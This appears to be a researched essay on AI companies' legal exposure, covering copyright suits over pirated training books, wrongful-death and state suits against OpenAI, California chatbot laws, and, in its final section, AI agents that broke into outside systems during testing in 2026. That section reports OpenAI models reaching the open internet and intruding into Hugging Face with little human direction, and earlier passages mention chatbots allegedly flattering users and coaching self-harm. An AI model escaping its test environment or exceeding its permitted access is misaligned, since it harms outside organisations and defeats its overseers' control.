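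Training is harder to classify under fair use. The company copies entire books, but it uses them to build a tool for drafting emails or writing code, which lawyers call a transformative purpose. Judge Vince Chhabria, who wrote the Kadrey opinion, considers the effect on the market more important than the purpose. He points out that a model trained on biographies can produce endless new ones, which may reduce sales of lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson.

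Copyright liability also begins earlier than liability for accidents. A driverless car can hit someone only once it is being driven, but a company that downloads a pirated library infringes copyright at that point, unless it has a defence, even if it never releases a model trained on it. Release can add to the legal risk, since outsiders can then look for signs of copying and owners may lose sales. Still, fear of copyright damages should influence the choice of data more than the date of launch.

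### How the damages grow

A copyright owner loses very little when a company copies a $20 book once, so US law lets the owner claim statutory damages, which the court sets for each work without proof of loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 a work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which broadly means that the company knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. Owners generally qualify only if they registered the copyright before the infringement or soon after publication.

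| Works copied | Usual minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 1,000 | $750,000 | $30 million | $150 million |
| 500,000 | $375 million | $15 billion | $75 billion |

Copyright law counts works rather than copies, so ten copies of one novel count as one work. If a company copies 500,000 books, one ruling on fair use may decide the outcome for all of them, so the risks don't average out as they would if each book were decided separately.

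Copyright damages become a serious threat only if many copyright owners can sue together. Thirteen writers, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta, which had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books. Even if every copy had been a different work and a jury had awarded the maximum for wilful copying, Meta would have owed just under $100 million. A class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, could have cost Meta hundreds of times as much.

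### How Meta came to use pirated books

Meta released its first Llama language model in February 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the training data included Books3, a collection containing copyrighted books at issue in the case before it. In October 2022, Meta had also downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers books free whether or not they are under copyright. At the time, Meta planned to test whether such books improved Llama and, if they did, to buy licences.

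Meta then tried to license the books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But most publishers turned out not to hold the right to license books for AI training, which belonged to individual authors, and only one publisher quoted a price. Meta paused the licensing effort on 7 April 2023, according to a letter to the judge from the writers' lawyer, Pritt (2025), *Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. That spring, after staff took the question to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on LibGen. It confirmed that LibGen held most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed, and gave up negotiating. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

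The difficulty of licensing explains much of this, but legal strategy may have contributed. One Meta manager warned colleagues that licensing even a single book would make it harder to rely on fair use. If Meta paid for some books, a court might ask why it hadn't paid for the rest. Fear of liability gave Meta a reason to behave worse, as it did when YouTube removed its button for reporting copyrighted videos.

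Meta employees knew that the books were pirated, and they rated the legal risk of training on LibGen "medium-high". Meta downloaded the files by torrenting, in which each user collects pieces of a file from many others and often uploads pieces in return. PC Gamer's *Court documents show not only did Meta torrent terabytes of pirated books* quotes one employee as saying that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right".

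The Verge's *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI* describes an undated email by Sony Theakanath, a product director. He wrote that Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after raising the matter with "MZ", subject to some agreed "mitigations". According to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025), the writers alleged in court that Zuckerberg himself gave the approval. Theakanath did not write this explicitly, but Meta is very unlikely to have gone ahead against Zuckerberg's wishes.

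The mitigations included removing data clearly marked as pirated and never mentioning LibGen in public. In another document, staff proposed deleting copyright notices and considered deleting the names of a paper's authors "to reduce liability". Deleting notices has an innocent reason, since a model learns very little from the same legal text repeated thousands of times, and Chhabria ruled for Meta on a separate claim over their removal. But keeping quiet about LibGen made a lawsuit less likely by making the copying harder to discover, and did nothing for the quality of the data or for the authors. An AI company can keep its training data secret, while a carmaker can't hide a fatal crash, and this may be one reason why Meta's wealth did so little to deter it.

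Most of the lawyers' advice remains secret. The public version of the memo about the escalation to Zuckerberg has a blacked-out section on legal risk. Pritt argued that Meta should lose legal privilege because its in-house lawyers had been involved in acquiring pirated books. The public record contains more about how other employees saw the lawyers. *Meta Employees Debated Using Copyrighted Books for AI Training, Court Documents Reveal* quotes Melanie Kambadur, a senior manager, as saying that the legal team had become "less conservative" about approving public data and that Meta now had "more money, more lawyers". Shavell's model predicts that more money makes a company more careful, but Kambadur seems to have treated it as a reason to expect faster approvals. A company that can afford longer litigation may reasonably take greater legal risks.

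### What Meta believed about its rivals

Theakanath called LibGen "essential" to matching the best models' test scores. He also wrote that OpenAI and the French start-up Mistral were known "through word of mouth" to be using it. Another Meta employee argued that many start-ups were probably already training on pirated books.

The rumour about OpenAI was at least partly right. OpenAI later said that former employees had created its LibGen datasets and that it last used them in 2021, before it released ChatGPT. Mistral had not said whether it used LibGen when The Verge reported on the email. Meta may therefore have followed OpenAI into a practice that OpenAI had already stopped, and followed Mistral on the basis of an unconfirmed rumour.

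The writers' lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta never needed pirated books, because it had also built models without LibGen. They said the piracy only made Llama "marginally better relative to some of its competitors". Theakanath evidently thought the gain was larger. On either view, Meta could have built a weaker model without the books, so it used them to catch up with its rivals.

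In April 2024 the New York Times reported on meetings at which Meta executives discussed their shortage of text and considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster. Some executives described OpenAI's use of copyrighted works as a "market precedent", and others cited Google's 2015 court victory over scanning library books.

The Google case gave Meta a real legal argument, although Google had worked with libraries and showed users only snippets. The "market precedent" was much weaker. Industry custom helps a defendant accused of negligence, but none of the four fair use factors concerns what competitors do. Following OpenAI might still have had practical advantages, since copyright owners might sue the leader first and lawmakers might hesitate to outlaw a whole industry's products. But Silverman and two other writers sued OpenAI and Meta on the same day in July 2023, so Meta gained no time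 by following OpenAI.

The Times also reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. According to the report, some people at Google knew but did not object, because Google had also trained on YouTube transcripts. Google said its agreements with video creators allowed it to do so.

### Two rulings in one week

Judge William Alsup ruled first, on 23 June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the maker of the Claude models. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that he found training on books "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and destroy the originals. But he refused to excuse the permanent central library Anthropic had built from pirated copies of books it could have bought, some of which it kept even after deciding not to train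 on them.

Two days later Chhabria ruled for Meta, whose conduct looked similar. The outcomes differed largely because Alsup treated keeping a library as a separate use with its own purpose, while Chhabria held that Meta's downloading shared the transformative purpose of the training, since Meta downloaded the books to train Llama. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* notes that Chhabria considered the pirated source relevant to bad faith but not enough to change the result.

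On training itself, Chhabria was less sympathetic to AI companies than Alsup. Alsup had compared the competing works a model might produce to those written by schoolchildren who had been taught to write well. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt", because one person with a model could produce countless competing works in very little time. He thought AI companies would usually have to pay for training material, and he dismissed the idea that this would stop the technology. Meta won because the thirteen writers had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to their sales, and the ruling bound only them and Meta. In theory, another company could do exactly what Meta did and lose if the writers suing it had better lawyers.

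Meta also still faces claims over torrenting. An engineer wrote a script to stop Meta from uploading the files once it had finished downloading them, but apparently nothing prevented uploading during the downloads. The writers say Meta's own expert estimated that other users could have received about 40 terabytes from Meta. Meta replies that this doesn't prove it uploaded any of the plaintiffs' books. In an *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), Chhabria let the writers add a claim that Meta had helped other people infringe, though he complained at length about their lawyers.

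Meta chose torrenting because it was faster, and so took on a second legal risk that buying the books would have avoided. It can't easily claim that the risk was obscure, because in comments to the Copyright Office in October 2023 it had listed "unauthorized file sharing" among the exploitative technologies that courts had refused to approve.

### What Anthropic paid

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library, and in July 2025 he let the authors sue as a class. Anthropic settled within weeks for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a work before fees and costs, which implies roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and much of the difference comes from duplicates and from books whose owners had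 not registered the copyright in time.

The $1.5 billion settlement was four times the usual statutory minimum for 500,000 works, which is $375 million. It was a tenth of the ordinary maximum and 2% of the maximum for wilful copying.

In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The settlement cost it up to 30% of a year's revenue at that rate. An award at the ordinary maximum would have exceeded the money it had just raised by $2 billion. Because Anthropic could afford the settlement but could not safely risk losing, it had a strong reason to settle even if it expected to win. Its revenue has since grown so much that the same payment would now be a far smaller burden.

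If buying and scanning a printed book costs $20, Anthropic could have acquired the 500,000 books lawfully for $10 million, less than 1% of the $1.5 billion settlement. Saving money therefore can't have been the main reason for the piracy. Alsup's ruling quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", which suggests that the company wanted to save time. A lead of several months might have been worth more than $1.5 billion to a company whose value later reached $183 billion, so the settlement doesn't show that the piracy was a bad business decision.

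Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement required it to destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them, but Claude stayed on the market. The settlement covers only past copying, so authors can still sue over what the models produce. The same sum would matter even less to Meta, which forecast $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. It is about a third of 1% of the lower figure. An injunction forcing Meta to withdraw and retrain its models might have worried it more.

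### Companies that waited or paid first

In January 2023 Google researchers described MusicLM, a model that generates music from written descriptions, and said they had no plans to release it. They mentioned the risk of misappropriating creative work and reported that about 1% of the outputs they tested approximately matched the training data. That May Google released an experimental version that blocked requests for particular artists.

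Fear of being sued by the record companies seems to explain this, but Google also needed them as partners. YouTube depends on their music, so Google risked losing valuable licences as well as losing in court. Google was releasing many AI products that spring in response to ChatGPT, so it probably didn't change its mind because the legal risk had fallen.

The start-ups Suno and Udio, which had no such partnerships to protect, released programs that generated complete songs with vocals. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both for up to $150,000 a work. One of Suno's early investors had told Rolling Stone that he might not have invested if Suno had started with record deals, because the company needed to build its product without constraints. He also recognised that the labels might sue his firm, which had more money than Suno.

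That is close to what Shavell would predict, and the gamble went fairly well. In November 2025 Suno raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion while the suits were still pending, and Warner settled with it days later in exchange for a licensing deal. Universal and Warner had by then signed similar agreements with Udio. As part of the deals, however, Udio stopped users downloading their songs, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Because the start-ups had launched before getting licences, they could show in negotiations that people wanted their products, but they were also being sued by the companies they were negotiating with.

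Adobe, which makes Photoshop, trained its Firefly image model on licensed photographs from its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and works whose copyright had expired. Firefly was released in March 2023, and its legal safety was a selling point for advertisers and publishers, who don't want a dispute over a picture they have already printed. Licensing was unusually easy for Adobe because it already ran a large stock-photo business. Adobe may not have been as careful with all its models. In December 2025 an author sued the company, claiming that it had trained a small language model on a dataset that included pirated books.

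### Promises to protect customers

Adobe offered to indemnify Firefly's business customers in June 2023. Over the next six months, four other suppliers of AI models and software made similar promises to their customers.

| Company | Announced in 2023 | Customers covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September | Businesses paying for its Copilot assistants, and later those using OpenAI's models through its cloud | Keep the content filters on; don't try to produce infringing material |
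| Google | October | Users of specified cloud and office products | Don't deliberately infringe |
| OpenAI | November | ChatGPT Enterprise customers and developers | Use the safety features; no cover if the customer should have known the output infringed |
| Anthropic | December | Commercial customers | Use the service as the contract allows |

An AI company's customer could face two kinds of copyright claim. If a travel agency uses a chatbot to write a brochure, a guidebook publisher might sue because the brochure repeats its text, or because the supplier trained the chatbot on the publisher's guidebooks. Google explicitly promised to cover both kinds of claim. Microsoft's promise focused on the first kind, which concerns the text or pictures that customers produce. None of the four promises covered people using free chatbots.

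An indemnity is worth no more than the supplier can pay. If the travel agency has a 1% chance of owing $10 million, Microsoft's promise is worth $100,000 to it. The same promise from a start-up with $500,000 in the bank is worth at most $5,000, and less if other customers make claims at the same time. Simultaneous claims are quite likely because a flaw in the training data affects everyone who uses the model. The wealth that makes large companies attractive to sue can therefore also help them win customers.

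The indemnities probably cost suppliers little at first, because copyright owners have mostly sued the companies that train models, which did the copying and have more money. Suppliers were already exposed to those suits, and the indemnities did not reduce that exposure. The indemnities removed an obstacle to sales by shifting to suppliers a risk that worried customers more, and their conditions gave customers a reason to keep the filters on.

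### The cases in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether training an AI system was fair use, and the AI company lost. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. ROSS trained it on material based on Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. The court found the use only minimally transformative because its purpose was much the same as Westlaw's. It also noted that ROSS's tool returned existing passages instead of writing new ones, so the ruling leaves open whether training chatbots is fair use.

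Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS was no longer operating by the time of the ruling, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). A start-up's lack of money evidently doesn't protect it from a plaintiff who mainly wants to stop a competitor. A large company also could have learned little by letting a start-up test the law, because the ruling took six years, and Meta released four generations of Llama in that time.

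The appeals court counted the loss of possible licence fees for AI training as harm to Thomson Reuters. Chhabria had rejected the writers' version of that argument, reasoning that copyright did not entitle them to such a market. If other courts follow the appeals court, each licence that a rich company signs will be further evidence that a market exists, which will make unlicensed copying riskier for everyone else. Sher Tremonte doubts that the next generation of start-ups could afford either the licences or the lawsuits.

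The largest American case, in a federal court in New York, combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by news publishers and others. The Rio Times reported that OpenAI asked the judge on 4 September 2026 to rule that training on news articles was fair use, and that he had not decided by early November.

European law has no general fair use defence, but the European Union lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court held that this exception did not protect OpenAI, whose models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word. The court treated the lyrics stored in the model as copies. A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because the model did not store them. Getty Images, which brought that case,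 had dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in Britain. The EU's Court of Justice is considering similar questions about chatbots in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, and its answer would bind courts in all 27 member states.

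## Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death must prove that it helped cause the death, and the company will usually point to other causes. Copyright owners, by contrast, can claim damages for each work a company copied without proving any loss. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, blaming its chatbot for his death. Dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over similar harms, and by October 2026 nine states were suing it too. The states want judges to order changes to how ChatGPT works and limit which models OpenAI may develop.

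### What the Raines have to prove

Adam first used ChatGPT for help with his maths homework, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). He died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

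Matthew and Maria Raine make seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, four of which concern ChatGPT as a product. The parents allege that its design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people about its dangers, and they bring each allegation under both strict liability and negligence. They might argue that the design was defective because a safer chatbot would have ended the conversation. Even if no safer design existed, they could win on the failure to warn by showing that OpenAI should have told parents about a danger.

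California law helps plaintiffs who bring strict liability claims over a product's design. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

The fifth claim relies on California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The last two are a wrongful death claim, which seeks compensation for the parents' own loss, and a survival action, which lets them pursue claims Adam could have brought if he had lived. The Raines also sued chief executive Sam Altman and unnamed employees and investors, whose money could help cover damages if OpenAI could not pay. Garcia's case against Character.AI's founders shows that it can be hard to hold individuals liable.

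Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". He expected to prove that the decision added hundreds of billions of dollars to the company's value. If he is right, damages for individual deaths could hardly have stopped the release. Even if an early launch was worth only $100 billion, a hundred verdicts the size of the $243 million one against Tesla would have taken less than a quarter of that.

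The Raines also allege that OpenAI had technology that stopped users from obtaining copyrighted material but did not use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If so, OpenAI took more care over copyright, where statutory damages are large and well known, than over self-harm, where courts had barely considered a chatbot maker's liability. But a request for song lyrics is also easier to recognise than a suicidal conversation, and ending such a conversation might leave someone without help.

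OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In November 2025, it told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Those facts would not necessarily defeat the claim, because a death can have several legal causes. But courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide, so the Raines may find it harder to prove causation than a design flaw.

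### Section 230 and free speech

AI companies have two possible defences that could end such a case before a jury considers causation.

Section 230 shields online services from liability for what other people publish, so it is poorly suited to chatbots, which compose their own replies. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is a provider of that information, so OpenAI would have to argue that a reply came from the user's prompt or the people who wrote the training data. That argument looks weak when the chatbot has composed new advice for one person.

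Even a service that mainly carries other people's posts can be liable for its own design. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. They claimed the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously before a fatal crash. Section 230 did not protect Snap because the parents' claim was about a filter that Snap itself had built.

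The free speech defence rests on the First Amendment. In the 1980s, California courts rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, partly because the song was protected speech. An AI company can argue that its users have the same right to receive a chatbot's words as listeners have to hear a song. A plaintiff can answer that Osbourne recorded one song for everybody, whereas a chatbot adapts what it writes to a particular child and can keep up the conversation for months.

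Whether a chatbot is a product affects both defences. In Garcia's case, the judge said it was one to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, is harder to classify because engineers influence it through training but users experience it only as words. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree.

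Two suits over the same deaths show how that could happen. An 83-year-old woman's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. The son's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case or put it on hold while the state case continued. He refused in April 2026 and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported. He decided only where the case could proceed, but the state and federal judges may now answer the same questions about product status differently.

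### From private suits to nine states

Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in California courts in early November 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. They claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures, and they wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert a user's emergency contact. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Character.AI. They cited at least six deaths and demanded stronger safeguards.

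In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The families keep separate claims but would share a trial judge, whose decision on whether the chatbot counts as a product could affect all of them. OpenAI's wins in some cases are therefore less likely to offset its losses in others, much as a single fair use ruling can affect claims over 500,000 books at once.

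Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had suppressed safety warnings and deceived the public, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). The suit makes ten claims and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier is seeking $10,000 per violation and told reporters that the total could reach billions (AFP, *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'*, 2026). A total of $2 billion would require 200,000 violations. In September, he also asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

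On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). West Virginia sued eight separate OpenAI companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Suing all eight may make it harder for OpenAI to confine a judgment to one subsidiary.

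The states' main claim is that OpenAI misled consumers by marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The claim avoids several of the Raines' difficulties. A state can usually prove deception without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's statements about its own product, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

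The states also call ChatGPT a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. They will have to persuade judges that an old doctrine often used against pollution and blocked roads also applies to a chatbot.

The states want far more than money:

- changes to how ChatGPT operates, especially with young users
- an end to allegedly misleading claims about its safety
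- in some cases, deletion of data that OpenAI allegedly collected unlawfully from minors
- a ban on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reported the states' demands about safety claims and data. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported the other two demands. The states are also seeking penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

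The last demand on the list would affect OpenAI's release decisions most, but it will probably be the hardest for the states to win. Judges normally limit an injunction to the wrong a plaintiff has proved, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with self-improving models. A judge would also have to decide what "aligned with human values" means.

OpenAI replied that no system was perfect, that it had introduced protections for different ages, and that it would keep improving them. None of these allegations has been proved in court.

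### What companies changed, and when

Before any verdict, AI companies made many of the changes that plaintiffs wanted. The last column of the table shows how each change relates to earlier lawsuits and to what rivals had done.

| Date | Company | Lawsuit or product change | Timing of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Garcia sues | – |
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Activity reports for parents | After Garcia's suit |
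| August 2025 | OpenAI | The Raines sue | – |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | After the Raine suit and Character.AI's parent reports |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Seven more private suits | – |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chats for under-18s | After Garcia's suit |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Delay to erotic conversations for adults | After the private suits |
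| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age estimation | After the Raine suit, before Florida's |
| January 2026 | Meta | Announces a suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters | After Character.AI's restriction |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | After suits over GPT-4o |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Florida sues | – |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | After Florida's suit, before the eight states' |
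| October 2026 | OpenAI | Eight states sue | – |

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. It released parental controls about five weeks later. The suit may have affected the release date, but it could have caused OpenAI to start the project only if the company began work after the suit and built the controls very quickly.

The effects of the publicity and the legal threat are hard to separate. Newspapers around the world covered Adam's death because of the lawsuit, so managers would have reacted in the same week whether they were worried about reputation or damages. GPT-4o's withdrawal also has a commercial explanation. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its users still chose the model each day, although some were very attached to it.

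OpenAI's age estimation came five months before Florida's suit, so it cannot have been a response to it, though the company may have expected suits of that kind. The system did not prevent the suit. Florida alleged that the free version of ChatGPT had no age verification "whatsoever", which can be true even if the software estimates ages, because an estimate isn't proof of age.

Character.AI's restriction on minors is better evidence that legal risk mattered, because the company gave up a service that some customers wanted. But Character.AI said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters two months later. It may have worried that a jury would compare it with Character.AI, but it may also have wanted to avoid bad press shortly before trials over its social networks.

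Anthropic barred under-18s from Claude before any of these suits were filed, so a company can take this precaution without being sued first. However, Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it gave up less than a consumer-focused company would have.

A company might also hesitate to fix a product if the fix could help a plaintiff in court. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove negligence. But California's highest court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The Raines could therefore try to use the parental controls as evidence that a safer design had been possible. OpenAI released the controls anyway, presumably because leaving the product unchanged would have risked more deaths and more lawsuits.

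### The cases against social media companies

Social media companies have faced similar claims about design for longer. Meta and YouTube lost an addiction lawsuit in Los Angeles earlier in 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported. In August Meta settled with 47 states, Washington, D.C., and US territories for up to $17.1 billion, a figure from Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to time limits for teenagers, quieter notifications and a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm.

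Meta's settlement shows how much state suits can increase expected liability. The maximum Meta agreed to pay is more than 11 times Anthropic's settlement with authors. A state can seek a penalty for each of thousands of violations, whereas a bereaved family seeks compensation for one death.

OpenAI responded by distinguishing its product from social media. In a letter of 28 August about California's chatbot bill, OpenAI (2026) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill "appropriately recognizes that AI is not social media". The distinction is partly fair, since a student asking for help with algebra isn't scrolling through an endless feed. But the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, which resembles the complaint against Meta. OpenAI's protections for teenagers also include break reminders and quiet hours, which one would expect in a product that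 people might use too much.

### Sexual images at xAI and its rivals

AI companies facing the same American laws have made very different choices about sexual images. In August 2025 xAI gave its image generator a "spicy" mode for suggestive content. Around the end of the year, users of xAI's social network, X, used the company's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including some minors. OpenAI and Google prohibited sexual images of real people made without consent, although users sometimes got around their filters.

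In January 2026 xAI first limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and California had opened an investigation. Within days, a woman sued, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of her. xAI therefore seems to have made these changes more in response to governments and public anger than to that lawsuit.

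Shavell's argument doesn't explain why xAI was less careful than its rivals. xAI had just raised $20 billion, so it could have paid many individual claims. It also published the pictures on its own network, which gave it more legal exposure than a company that only generated them. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, and tighter filters would have weakened that appeal. OpenAI considered sexual material too, but the feature it delayed was for conversations with adults, which need not involve a real person who has refused consent.

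### Why OpenAI supported California's chatbot law

In October 2025 California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, which requires companies to monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts (CalMatters, 2025). Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or behave in certain other harmful ways, and few developers could promise that a chatbot would never do so.

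Its successor, SB 1119, is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, companies must determine users' ages, limit children's use by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm or simulating romance with a child. Most of these duties begin in July 2027. Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

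OpenAI strongly supported the bill, while some trade groups opposed it. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of these groups, objected to how the bill defined harm and to duties that seemed to cover adults. OpenAI may have supported the bill to protect children, or to get a clear rule that courts would use when deciding whether it had been careful enough.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. On 18 August, before the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and it places teenagers in that version automatically. A company that wanted only to look responsible could also have supported something cheaper, because the law exposes OpenAI to large penalties. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so a faulty setting that affected a million Californian children could cost $5 billion.

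But OpenAI also helped shape the rule. Early in 2026 it proposed a ballot measure with Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, then dropped it after criticism. Lawmakers built on that measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The resulting rule requires reasonable measures, much as a negligence rule would, instead of AB 1064's near-guarantee of safety.

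Lawmakers also narrowed families' right to sue. The July version let families seek punitive damages. Under the final law, a family can recover actual damages and legal fees for breaches of certain duties, but financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must be serious. Another new California law that day was tougher on social media. Large platforms that carelessly injure a child can owe three times the actual damages or $5,000 per violation up to $1 million, whichever is greater, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). If a child's actual damages were $50,000, a family could recover at least $150,000 from a social media platform but only $50,000, plus legal fees, under the chatbot law.

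OpenAI dated its support letter 28 August, the day lawmakers amended the bill to narrow the lawsuits families could bring. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cited a Politico report that Altman had tried to speak to the governor the week before the bill passed. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and nobody has shown that Altman obtained the amendment. The matching dates show only that OpenAI supported the bill by the time lawmakers amended it.

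OpenAI could offer compliance with Adam's Law as evidence of reasonable care in later cases, but a jury could still decide that the company should have done more. If OpenAI broke the law and the breach caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, California courts could presume negligence. The July version also left families free to bring other claims alongside the new one.

OpenAI probably supported the bill more because it wanted a manageable standard than purely as a precaution. It already had many of the required features, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. It was also asking Congress for national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, and one standard would be easier to meet than the orders of nine state courts. ChatGPT for Teens could still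 be a real safeguard, even if OpenAI also wants lawmakers to make it the standard by which courts judge every company.

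## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code or using websites, can harm the public before their maker releases them, unlike chatbots. In 2026 agents from several large companies broke into other organisations' computers, mostly while the companies were still testing or training them. Delaying a launch would not have prevented these intrusions, so a company that feared being sued over them had to stop the testing or training itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of this work. The dates give some idea of whether the law had much influence on those decisions.

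### The intrusions

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the models reached the open internet on 9 July and two days later broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They took about 17,000 actions in under two days, with little or no human direction. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said several days later that its models were responsible.

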